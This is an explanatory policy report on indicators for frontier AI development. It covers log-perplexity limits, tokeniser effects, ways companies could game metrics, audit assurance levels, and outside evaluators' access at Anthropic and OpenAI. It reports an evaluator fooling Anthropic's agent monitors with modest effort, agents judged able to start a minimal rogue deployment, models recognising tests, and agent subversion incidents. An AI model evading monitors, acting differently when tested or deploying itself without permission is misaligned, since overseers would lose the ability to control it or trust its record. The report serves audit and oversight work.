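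Finally, the definitions will have to change as the work changes. When they do, a company should calculate the indicator under both the old and new definitions for at least one period and publish both results. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether the indicator changed because the company did or because the definition did.

### Log-perplexity

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed log-perplexity as a common indicator. It avoids several of these problems because a computer calculates it from a model and a text, so nobody has to run a survey, judge who led a task or define the boundary of safety research.

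The model in question is a base model, the product of pre-training. This is the long first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Later stages, which go by the name of post-training, turn the base model into an assistant or an agent. To score a base model, the company gives it a text that was absent from the training data. At every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the company notes the probability of the token that really does come next. AI Engineer's *pretraining and midtraining* sets out the usual formula, which in plain notation is:

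log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens scored, Σ means adding up the results for all of them, and ln is the natural logarithm. Perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to this value.

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the negative logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. Their average is 0.77, so the perplexity is about 2.15. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱* (2026) explains that a perplexity of 10 corresponds to a model that has narrowed the next token down to ten equally likely candidates, and that the theoretical minimum is 1, for a model that predicts every token with certainty.

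According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI tests its base models on a fixed snapshot of its internal code. OpenAI had chosen this kind of text before the proposal. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI staff who call the internal codebase their best held-out text because they know it is not on the public internet. They also joke that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single repository that holds all of a company's code).

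The table gives the main values, with a conversion to perplexity that assumes natural logarithms.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning in writing |
| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 2.27 | None given |
| The model that began to solve open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
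| Models still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative capabilities, of an unknown kind |

In nearly four years of extremely expensive work, the effective number of candidates for the next token fell only from about 2.7 to about 2.1. But most tokens in code are easy to predict, and a model that already gets those right can improve only on the difficult ones, which may well be the ones that require some understanding of what the program does.

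Pachocki argues for log-perplexity because it has stayed informative while other measures have gone out of date. The benchmarks used to test GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely useless by the time of GPT-4, and those earlier models would score close to zero on most of today's benchmarks. Log-perplexity applies to all of these models. It also has an advantage over compute as a common limit. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by thezvi, points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A cap on compute would therefore let models keep improving every year, while a cap on perplexity would prevent that improvement in pre-training.

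Companies could also report log-perplexity in the same way whether humans or AI did all of their research. OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in its curve during 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, with automation playing a smaller part, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

### The proposed limits

The proposal combines publishing the numbers with common limits on development. Pachocki wants an industry standard that specifies the first limit and what developers must achieve in understanding and monitoring their models before going past it. His example of such an achievement is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits would follow.

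Pachocki gives two reasons to move quickly. The first is that models improved suddenly at mathematics, and something similar could happen in pre-training research, perhaps as soon as 2027. AI will also help with alignment and monitoring, but he thinks it probably won't do so fast enough to keep up. The second is that, as models approach the range from 0.68 to 0.70, OpenAI expects them to recognise more often that they are being tested or trained, and expects the main methods of checking their alignment to become less reliable. He therefore wants shared norms for evaluating such models by the time anyone first uses them.

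The proposal is still an outline. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that he did not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify that a company had reached it. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast about capabilities, not the proposed limit.

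With a limit of this kind, a company could estimate whether a planned training run would cross it before spending the money, and an auditor could ask for the forecast. This is possible because developers can predict the final loss of a large run from much smaller ones. OpenAI's 2023 "GPT-4 Technical Report" describes predicting the model's loss on the company's internal codebase from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Most safety thresholds lack this advantage. With a threshold for dangerous capabilities, for example, a company often has to build the model before it can find out whether the model crosses it.

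### Different tokens, different scores

A direct comparison between companies requires the same test text and the same tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, announced that MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are directly comparable because OpenAI let Microsoft use its test text and both companies' models use the same tokeniser. Suleyman calls the access to OpenAI's text a special case, and other developers cannot count on either condition.

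Log-perplexity is an average per token, and different tokenisers cut text into tokens of different sizes. One tokeniser may treat a common phrase of code as a single token while another splits it into three. A longer token is usually harder to predict, because the model has to get more text right at once, but the same text then contains fewer tokens. O’Shei’s main technical objection in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (2026) is that two models of identical capacity can show very different losses because one has a larger vocabulary.

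Suleyman suggests that companies may have to report bits per byte instead. A byte is a fixed unit of stored text, roughly one character in English or in code, and its size does not depend on the tokeniser. The conversion takes two steps. Dividing the loss by ln 2 (about 0.693) turns natural-logarithm units, or nats, into bits. Dividing by the average number of bytes in a token then spreads those bits over the text:

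bits per byte = loss in nats ÷ (bytes per token × ln 2)

Suppose two companies each report a loss of 0.80 per token. If the first company's tokens average 4 bytes and the second's average 5, the first model needs 0.289 bits per byte and the second needs 0.231. The second model is therefore a fifth better at predicting the same text, even though the reported losses are identical. If the second model also needed 0.289 bits per byte, its reported loss would be 1.00, which on OpenAI's scale would put it slightly behind GPT-3.5.

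This largely answers O'Shei's point about vocabularies, at least for models that can read the whole test text. The conversion is arithmetic, and a company needs to disclose only one more number, the average length of its tokens on that text. The same problem may affect OpenAI's own series. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokeniser, and OpenAI moved to a larger one, o200k, with GPT-4o. thezvi worries that the published curve may not correct for this change. If it does not, and if the newer tokens contain more code on average, the curve understates how much the base models improved after GPT-4. OpenAI could remove the uncertainty by publishing the series in bits per byte.

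Measuring in bits per byte doesn't correct for differences between texts. Some text is more predictable than other text, and a model's rank may depend on the sample. Smith, Richardson, Dodge and their colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called Paloma because researchers commonly reported perplexity on a single body of text and assumed the result held for others. Paloma measures how well a model predicts text from 546 domains of English and code, down to individual Reddit forums and programming languages. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem in a footnote, where it says that skill at predicting code is a poor proxy for the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data. A model trained mainly on code could beat a more general model on OpenAI's test but lose to it on legal or medical text.

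A common indicator should therefore use a panel of texts and report each score separately. Microsoft seems to broadly agree. Suleyman says developers will need other test sets and has committed Microsoft to reporting results on a common one.

### How far to trust the published curve

Even with one company, one tokeniser and one text, the curve can mislead if the text is not new to the model. If the text resembles the training data too closely, as Lockwood explains, a change that merely makes a model memorise better will look like a gain in intelligence. Private code is a good but imperfect defence against this. OpenAI's agents work on the internal codebase every day, so their transcripts probably contain pieces of it. If OpenAI trained later models on such transcripts, or published some of the code as open source, those models' scores would overstate their improvement. There is no public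 evidence that this happened, but an auditor would need to rule it out.

Overlap also comes in degrees. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) measures it by counting how often each word occurs in a training corpus, then calculating how surprising a test's words would be to somebody who knew only those frequencies. The lower the result, the more similar the two vocabularies are. The paper applied this method to ten benchmarks and four training datasets, with models of 400 million to 3 billion parameters, which is very small by frontier standards. Word counts cannot show whether a passage was copied whole, so an auditor would also have to search the training data for exact matches. But word counts could help identify an unfair advantage that a search for copies would miss. OpenAI's training data may resemble OpenAI's style of programming more than Microsoft's data does, in which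 case 0.819 slightly understates the ability of Microsoft's model.

According to thezvi, OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out text is small. This matters less for a trend than for a limit. Every model is tested on the same text, so an unusually difficult passage raises all the scores together, but a limit depends on the level of the score and not just on the change. A small sample is more of a problem if a few projects or programming habits dominate it, because a new model may then do better by knowing those habits.

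The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi reads the curve as showing little difference between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a very large improvement from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. thezvi doubts that measurement explains this but considers it possible. A change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could have flattened the early part of the curve, but it could hardly have produced the later, steep part unless OpenAI changed tokenisers again. Otherwise, one would have to suspect the test text or the training data, and only someone with access to both could check.

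Even if the flat stretch is entirely real, it raises a more serious difficulty. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's models went from answering questions to carrying out long technical tasks. Most of that progress came from post-training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI lists among its proposal's weaknesses that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically increases capabilities without lowering perplexity. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's score would therefore have permitted nearly all the progress of the next three years. Perplexity does seem to miss "at least half the picture", as thezvi writes.

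OpenAI names two further weaknesses. Predicting tokens does not correspond directly to any task that people care about, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Some of what comes next in a program is arbitrary, such as the name a programmer gives a variable, so no model will ever predict the text perfectly. The measured loss is the sum of this unavoidable part and the model's avoidable error. A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 halves the avoidable error if the unavoidable part of OpenAI's text is 0.60, but removes only a fifth of it if the unavoidable part is 0.30. Equal falls in loss may therefore represent very unequal gains in ability, and OpenAI expects small falls near the lowest possible loss to correspond to large gains.

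It is also unclear how the scores relate to danger. Pachocki admits that nobody could have known beforehand which capabilities would appear at which level, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, made the same observation about the published graph. thezvi accepts that lower loss and better mathematics arrived together but asks how much of the connection is causal, since nearly everything about these models improves over time. O'Shei goes further and argues that perplexity "cannot tell you what an agent will do when handed an API key", a credential that lets software use other services. He would prefer checkpoints that test what models do in isolated environments, including whether they stay within their permissions.

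O'Shei is right about what perplexity omits, but his alternative, testing behaviour, covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. Pachocki is concerned with capabilities that nobody is testing for yet. The two approaches complement each other better than either side suggests. Perplexity is a reasonable trigger for examining a model more closely, but it is poor evidence that the model is safe, so a score above the limit should never excuse a company from the other tests.

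### When a figure becomes a limit

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target. A limit on log-perplexity also reverses the usual incentive. A company that wants to impress investors or recruits would like a low loss, and may be tempted to choose a test text that is easy for its model to predict. If the company must stop at 0.70, it would instead like its reported loss to stay high while its product keeps getting better.

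It could achieve this without reporting a single false number. Suppose that a base model has a loss of 0.69 with tokens of 4 bytes, which breaks the limit. The same quality of prediction with tokens of 4.2 bytes gives a loss of about 0.72, which does not. Bits per byte close this loophole, since both versions come out at 0.249. Other methods survive the conversion:

- The company could stop pre-training at 0.71 and spend the remaining compute on reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for successful results.
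- It could hold back much of its code until a later stage of training, so that the model that officially counts as the base model does badly on a test made of code.
- It could score the model on short extracts. Models predict better when they have more of the preceding text, so cutting that text short raises the measured loss.

Each of these requires a further rule specifying which version of the model counts, at what stage, and with how much preceding text. The rule about the stage will be the hardest to write. OpenAI admits that algorithmic progress can blur the line between training phases, and a limit on pre-training would give every developer a reason to blur it further.

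Setting limits on other indicators would distort them too. If a regulator capped the share of AI-led tasks, the earlier company with 26 such tasks out of 100 could record each pair of them as one task. It would then report 13 out of 87, or about 15%, without changing its research. A minimum for safety compute would encourage companies to count more of their compute as serving safety. If a regulator required monitors to check every agent action, a company might comply by moving some agents to a platform the definition doesn't cover. The figures in all these cases would be accurate, so the auditor would have to confirm them. False reporting is a separate problem that calls for different tests.

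Companies could also interpret the condition for going past a limit in their own favor. If developers may continue once they have a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, someone must decide whether a given tool counts as a successor, and a company with a finished model waiting will be inclined to say yes. A better condition would specify a result, such as the proportion of staged sabotage attempts that the new monitor must catch in tests that outsiders design.

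Some gaming is probably unavoidable, but that isn't a good reason to reject every limit. People game tax law too, and it still raises money. Two precautions would help a good deal. Developers could use several indicators that are hard to manipulate together, which is presumably why Pachocki wrote of perplexity "and other measurements". The definition could also include a general rule against rearranging work mainly to change the score, with an auditor free to report that a company has done so. Someone would need the authority to interpret that rule and to amend it when a new loophole appears.

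### Who could write and maintain the definitions

That body does not exist yet. Pachocki called for an industry standard in late November, which would make little sense if one already existed. Several kinds of organisation could take on part of the work, and each has done something related.

Formal standards bodies have the most experience in writing definitions that outsiders can apply. In December 2023, the International Organization for Standardization and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages its work with AI. In 2025 they added ISO/IEC 42006, which covers the bodies that certify organisations against it. An auditor could use these standards to check whether a company has a sound process for measuring things, but neither standard defines the share of research that AI leads or the compute that counts as safety work. The European committees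 CEN and CENELEC have been writing standards to support the EU's AI Act, but these mainly cover high-risk products, not a developer's use of its own models. All these bodies work by consensus over several years, which suits a stable technology better than one whose developers expect upheaval in 2027.

Industry forums could move faster. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and it has published technical reports on how to assess dangerous capabilities. Its members employ the people who know where the records are and how somebody might manipulate them. But the members would be writing their own rules, and rivals who agree to limit their products would have to consider competition law. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, offers a useful precedent for the test texts. For its AILuminate safety benchmark, released in December 2024, it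 published some prompts for practice and kept others hidden so that developers could not train on them.

Government institutes are better placed to keep test texts secret. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in 2023, and it houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. Britain's AI Security Institute released Inspect, software for running evaluations, in 2024. Shared software helps standardize an indicator, because companies that run the same program on the same text calculate the result in the same way. An institute could keep a set of private texts, replace part of it each year, and compute every developer's bits per byte itself. To do so, it would need access to base models, which companies rarely give outsiders.

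So far, the definitions in use have come from research organisations with no official standing. Anthropic adopted Epoch AI's automation scale for its index, and the Centre for the Governance of AI has described its 14 metrics in enough detail to serve as a first draft. The first standards will probably arise this way, with companies borrowing a published scale and a more formal body adopting it later. Sam Altman suggested a possible route in a post quoted by thezvi, where he noted that the signatories of the White House Accord had agreed to establish standards and best practices, and said that a discussion of perplexity could further these goals.

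The companies do not have to wait for any of this before publishing. thezvi argues that comparability across developers hardly matters at first, because the trend within one family of models is already informative. He wants Anthropic and Google to publish their scores, but grants that Anthropic may have a legal reason not to. After its public share offering, it is in a quiet period until 14 December, and any new figure might expose it to claims that it should have told investors earlier. Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations, though thezvi complains that it has not named a concrete alternative. If it does publish a series on its own code with its own tokeniser, it should also report the average number of bytes per token.

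## What an auditor needs to see

Once a shared definition settles what to compute, an auditor needs the underlying records, which differ greatly between published indicators. Anthropic based its 6% figure for safety compute on an allocation ledger and its 26% figure for AI-led work on Slack messages and similar documents. Neither source can be used to check the other figure, so an auditor would need access to both.

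### From published summaries to private conversations

Published summaries give an outsider the least to work from, but they were enough to show that Anthropic's counts of transcripts and of agent decisions fit badly together. Only the company can explain why, so the next step is usually to ask it. When METR reviewed an early Anthropic risk report in October 2025, the company supplied existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees. The existing documents are probably the best evidence, since nobody wrote them to satisfy a reviewer, but with this kind of access the company still chooses which ones to hand over.

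Outsiders have more experience with access to models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about capabilities and safeguards. For a test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received the final model and a "railfree" version through an API, a software connection for sending a model requests and reading its replies. It also received the model's raw chain of thought and updated answers to a questionnaire. This is a lot of access by the standards of 2023, when METR's testers never had the final GPT-4, but it would not let anyone check the figures in OpenAI's research-acceleration reports.

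The table lists the main kinds of access and the indicators an auditor could check with each. A training checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training.

| Access | Indicators the auditor can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Published summaries | None directly, only whether the figures agree with each other | Everything about the underlying records |
| Query logs and other work records (what staff asked of AI systems, what agents did, messages about the work) | R&D Automation Index; agent success rates; agent spending and agent-workdays | Work that nobody recorded |
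| Compute ledgers | Safety share of compute; split between research, internal use and customers; capital share, with the financial accounts | Whether jobs carry the right labels |
| Monitoring records | Coverage, latency and escalation rate; subversion incidents | Misbehaviour that the monitors missed |
| Code, including the scripts and instructions behind each figure | Whether the company computed what its definition says; defects in AI-generated code | Whether the data fed into the scripts were complete |
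| Unreleased models and training checkpoints | Log-perplexity; speed-up in capabilities; gap between internal and public models; detection rate in staged sabotage | Models that the company did not mention |
| Unsupervised talks with staff | Survey results; AI's part in high-stakes decisions; gaps in all the other records | How candid people are, and how well they remember |

Reading a sample of the logs is often not enough. Anthropic's online monitor blocked about one agent decision in 47,000, so a random sample of 1,000 decisions would have about a 2% chance of including even one block. An auditor who wants to judge whether the blocks were justified needs to query the full logs to find them. The auditor should also draw any random sample, because otherwise the result depends on the company choosing it in good faith.

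A compute ledger records which job ran on which chips and for how long. It does not show whether a job labeled "evaluation" was safety research or a routine check on a product before launch, so the auditor also needs to examine some of the jobs.

To check a statistic, an auditor needs the instructions and code used to produce it. Without them, the auditor can repeat the company's arithmetic but not its measurement. Claude did most of the rating behind the 26%, for example, and a small change in its instructions could move many tasks from AL3 to AL4. Similarly, when a company measures a base model's log-perplexity, a few lines in a script determine how much preceding text the model gets.

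Staff can point out what the records omit. An engineer may know that a busy group of agents runs on a platform the monitors do not cover, or that one team stopped documenting its tasks in June. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR, in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio, that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. These conversations need to be private, because few people will contradict their employer's published figure in front of a manager.

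Answering some questions requires nearly every kind of access. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR urged independent investigations into why agents misbehave, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR said that investigators would have to run all the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, reconstruct the incident from complete transcripts or environments, and interview staff. It acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. One of GovAI's 14 metrics requires grading subversion incidents by severity, which would take a smaller investigation of the same kind for each serious case.

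### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues tie the strength of an auditor's conclusion to the auditor's access. Each of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) includes all the access of the levels below it. They designed the levels for claims about safety and security, but the levels fit internal indicators fairly well.

An audit for limited assurance, or AAL-1, covers a single AI system and lasts from a few weeks to a few months. The auditor tests several versions of the model through an API, reads its chain of thought, and can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The auditor learns about the company from an organisation chart, a few interviews and some attestations about training. A typical conclusion would be that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. The auditor takes the company's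 statements largely at face value and could miss an undisclosed model. An AAL-1 auditor could report that Anthropic has a written method for the automation index and that nothing about the method looked obviously wrong.

An AAL-2 audit, which provides moderate assurance, takes months or longer and relies mainly on direct evidence. The company shares samples of its training and testing logs, its compute allocation records, its records of governance decisions, part of its training data and its information on past incidents. The auditor interviews people in safety, security, policy and product teams, sees some of the models' internal workings, and repeats a sample of the company's own evaluations. The auditor can then conclude, for example, that the company's capability evaluations are reproducible and that it followed its release procedure for a given model. This is the first level at which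 an auditor could check the share of compute that goes to safety, because the AAL-1 auditor does not get the compute records. The auditor can still miss sophisticated fraud and problems in areas that were not sampled.

High assurance, AAL-3, requires a multi-year engagement by a lead auditor with many subcontractors. The auditor may examine any system, process or decision, interview all relevant staff, inspect every model in full, and continuously read internal communications about safety and security. Cryptographic records of the computing work let the auditor confirm that no training run above an agreed size has gone undisclosed. An auditor of the automation index could rule out that a large body of research was missing from the records. Deception might still succeed if it involved compromised monitoring equipment or collusion between several parties.

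AAL-4, very high assurance, has to hold even if the company is determined to cheat. Several independently selected teams work continuously, inspect facilities at short notice and take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering. Whistleblowers can earn bounties for revealing compute that the company did not account for. The auditor could then confirm that the company kept to agreed restrictions on its models. Brundage and colleagues intend this level for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. If rival governments ever adopt a limit on log-perplexity, they will probably want AAL-4.

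The paper estimates, with what it calls very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2. The two higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's agent usage was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $880,000 a year. A company that can spend that much on a typical researcher can afford an auditor, so money does not seem to be the main obstacle.

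The levels fit Anthropic's automation index badly. Anthropic computed the index partly from Slack messages, so re-rating a sample of that work, an ordinary AAL-2 procedure, requires reading some of them. But Brundage and colleagues introduce access to internal communications only at AAL-3, which they thought might become feasible in early 2027 at best. It would make more sense to state a level for each indicator than for the audit as a whole, because a company may well give auditors full access to its compute ledger and hardly any to its messages.

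### What an internal audit team could prepare

Outsiders often have very little time. OpenAI at first allowed the investigators of the Hugging Face attack only two of their six days on site, according to Mother Jones. If investigators must spend those days finding out which records exist, they will have little time to read them. A team inside the company could do much of this work beforehand.

Jonas Schuett of GovAI proposed in 2023 that frontier developers set up an internal audit function, as banks and many other large companies have done. This is a team of employees that assesses whether the company's risk management works. It is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. Schuett was mainly concerned with giving the board accurate information, but the same team could prepare a good deal for an outside auditor of internal indicators:

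- an inventory of every model in internal use, released or not, and of every platform on which agents run;
- a fixed copy of the records behind each published figure, with the definition and scripts that applied at the time;
- a list of exclusions and manual corrections, with the reason for each;
- a reconciliation of the compute ledger with the computing capacity that the company owns or rents;
- the team's own earlier findings, and what management did about them.

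The second item would need planning at a company whose agents make more than a billion decisions a month, because storing full details of all of them for years may be impractical. The internal team could keep every blocked decision, which at Anthropic's August rate means about 21,000 a month, and a random sample of one in a thousand of the rest, or about a million a month. It would have to set that rule in advance so that nobody could later choose which records to keep.

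Outside auditors risk reviewing only what the company has prepared for them. Internal auditors are still employees, and their inventory will omit any system that nobody told them about. International standards for financial audits address a similar problem by letting external auditors use the internal team's work but holding the external auditors solely responsible for the audit opinion. An outside auditor of indicators should likewise draw some samples from the original records and ask staff what the inventory leaves out.

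### One set of questions for four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot published in May, is the closest thing so far to a common audit. METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March, looking at the AI agents each company used internally.

METR wanted to know whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It considered what the agents could do, whether they would attempt harm, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used those models. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have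 hidden one of significant scale from an active investigation by the company.

Risk assessments usually cover one model at the time of its public release. METR considers periodic assessment of a whole company much more promising. Most internal indicators require this approach, because a compute budget or a fleet of agents isn't specific to any one model. METR also asked four competitors comparable questions at the same time, which no company could have arranged for itself.

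The depth of access varied between companies, however. At Anthropic, a METR researcher spent weeks inside the company testing the software that monitors its agents. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. METR could not have learned this from a questionnaire or a coverage figure. For the other three companies, it seems to have relied mainly on the companies' own accounts of their monitoring.

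OpenAI later agreed to a comparable exercise, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. The researchers could consult internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. Even under these conditions, they found several new vulnerabilities.

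### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators have started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that by mid-October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that the company encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. The arrangement is separate from the assessment METR published in November, as Sam McCandlish explained in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced.

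Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations, while those in the middle tier receive more information and have more freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after the review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI company owned by Accenture, and has held talks with others, including Hugging Face.

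Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits even to METR. None of Anthropic's three September measurements seems to depend on these, so METR could in principle check all three. The exclusion of architecture may matter for judging whether monitoring works. METR's spring report found that monitors which read an agent's reasoning were likely to work, partly because architecture information showed that the companies' best models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. If a later model could, monitoring records would become much less informative. An evaluator without access to the architecture might have to rely on an attestation that the model could not do this.

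Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station permanently in the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that large banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established process. He says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and expects the six to spend most of their capacity keeping up with what employees produce.

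Krell is right about coverage. If all six people only read transcripts, at 20 a day each, they would read 600 in a working week, or 0.6% of the 100,000 that Anthropic's offline monitor flags. But a random sample of 600 would be enough to estimate the share of wrongly flagged transcripts to within about four percentage points. Six people with free access can therefore check Anthropic's published figures reasonably well, though they cannot guarantee that they haven't missed something serious.

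### OpenAI's four agreements

In October, a month after Sam Altman matched Amodei's pledge by promising "employee-like access", METR described what it thought auditors would need. In one proposal, reported by NDTV, it asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and to be open about the limits on access. In another, it set out a method for assessing alignment, meant to establish the worst that a developer's agents might plausibly do. According to Mother Jones, METR wrote that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools.

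OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. Its assessors are METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test AI models for safety risks, and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability. The table draws on the companies' announcements as reported by thezvi, Mother Jones and ITPro (*OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). A rollout is the record of a model's single attempt at a task.

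| Assessor | Scope | Duration | Records | Staff contact | Who sets the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a broader assessment of monitors agreed only in outline | A first phase that covers one training run | Sampled checkpoints, training and evaluation rollouts, and monitoring records for that run | None among the announced items | METR sets priorities within the agreed run, access and resources |
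| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, evaluation results, records of training interventions, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour | Staff approved by OpenAI; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others who approach it | Four claims agreed with OpenAI |
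| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's post-training alignment evaluations | Six weeks; about eight more intended for early 2027 | Selected models, the evaluations and their results, data on model behaviour, safety case documents | Researchers approved by OpenAI | Agreed with OpenAI, whose own tests are the subject |
| Goodfire | Analysis of model internals to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment | A continuing collaboration | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, without an itemised list | Embedded with OpenAI's researchers, the main audience for its findings | Largely OpenAI's research needs |

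Apollo's part is the most clearly specified. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Each claim could turn out to be false, which is a merit in an audit criterion. The third is close to GovAI's count of subversion incidents, and OpenAI is in effect claiming that this count is zero.

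The assessors will examine how OpenAI's models behave and how well its safeguards work. The announced scopes do not include agent success rates, agent-workdays, spending, workweeks by research area or log-perplexity, so OpenAI's figures on how much of its research AI now does will still not be independently verified.

Critics say the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. An employee can normally read the company's Slack and talk to any colleague, but the assessors can do neither. Someone at OpenAI who isn't on the approved list and wants to tell Apollo something awkward will know that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Mother Jones notes that OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, calls METR's scope extremely narrow, and OpenAI concedes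 in a footnote that it is narrower than METR proposed. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment and had also asked to analyse internal incidents.

thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he regards as the evaluators' primary function. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, recalls outside auditors negotiating with the company over small improvements in access. He asked his colleagues why these conversations were taking place at all, given Altman's public commitment, and says that nobody had a good answer.

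OpenAI says that access should depend on what each evaluation needs. In a post quoted by ITPro, it says that assessors receive some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code, model checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems. It describes the agreements as a first phase, and told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. It developed the procedures with the assessors' input, to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. Confidentiality is a legitimate concern, since an evaluator who works at several companies could carry valuable knowledge from one to another. OpenAI also says the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord. thezvi finds that plausible, but takes OpenAI's silence about Altman's much stronger pledge as a sign that the company is backing away from that pledge.

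Agreed scopes are useful because a small team with a precise claim to test will probably find out more than the same team with access to the whole company and no specific claim. Calvin and thezvi both accept the four projects as a reasonable first step. But an assessment can be limited in scope without limiting the assessor's access within that scope. Financial auditors also have a well-defined task, and under international standards they should accept it only if management agrees to unrestricted access to the people from whom they need evidence. Apollo could keep its four claims and still talk freely to anyone at OpenAI who knows something about them. The lack of standards for embedded assessors does not explain why it cannot, because Anthropic had accepted looser terms a month earlier.

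Both companies now give outsiders some of the access that Brundage and colleagues' scale assigns to AAL-2. METR's access at Anthropic comes closer to the full level because it covers incidents and company practices as well as models. At OpenAI, assessors will see the right kind of records, but only for one training run or one set of tests, so they will be able to conclude little about the company as a whole. The follow-on assessment that OpenAI and Transluce intend for early 2027 would widen this access somewhat by including information on how evaluation results affect decisions to release a model. The announced terms of the first phase do not mention this kind of governance record.

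## How an auditor tests a reported figure

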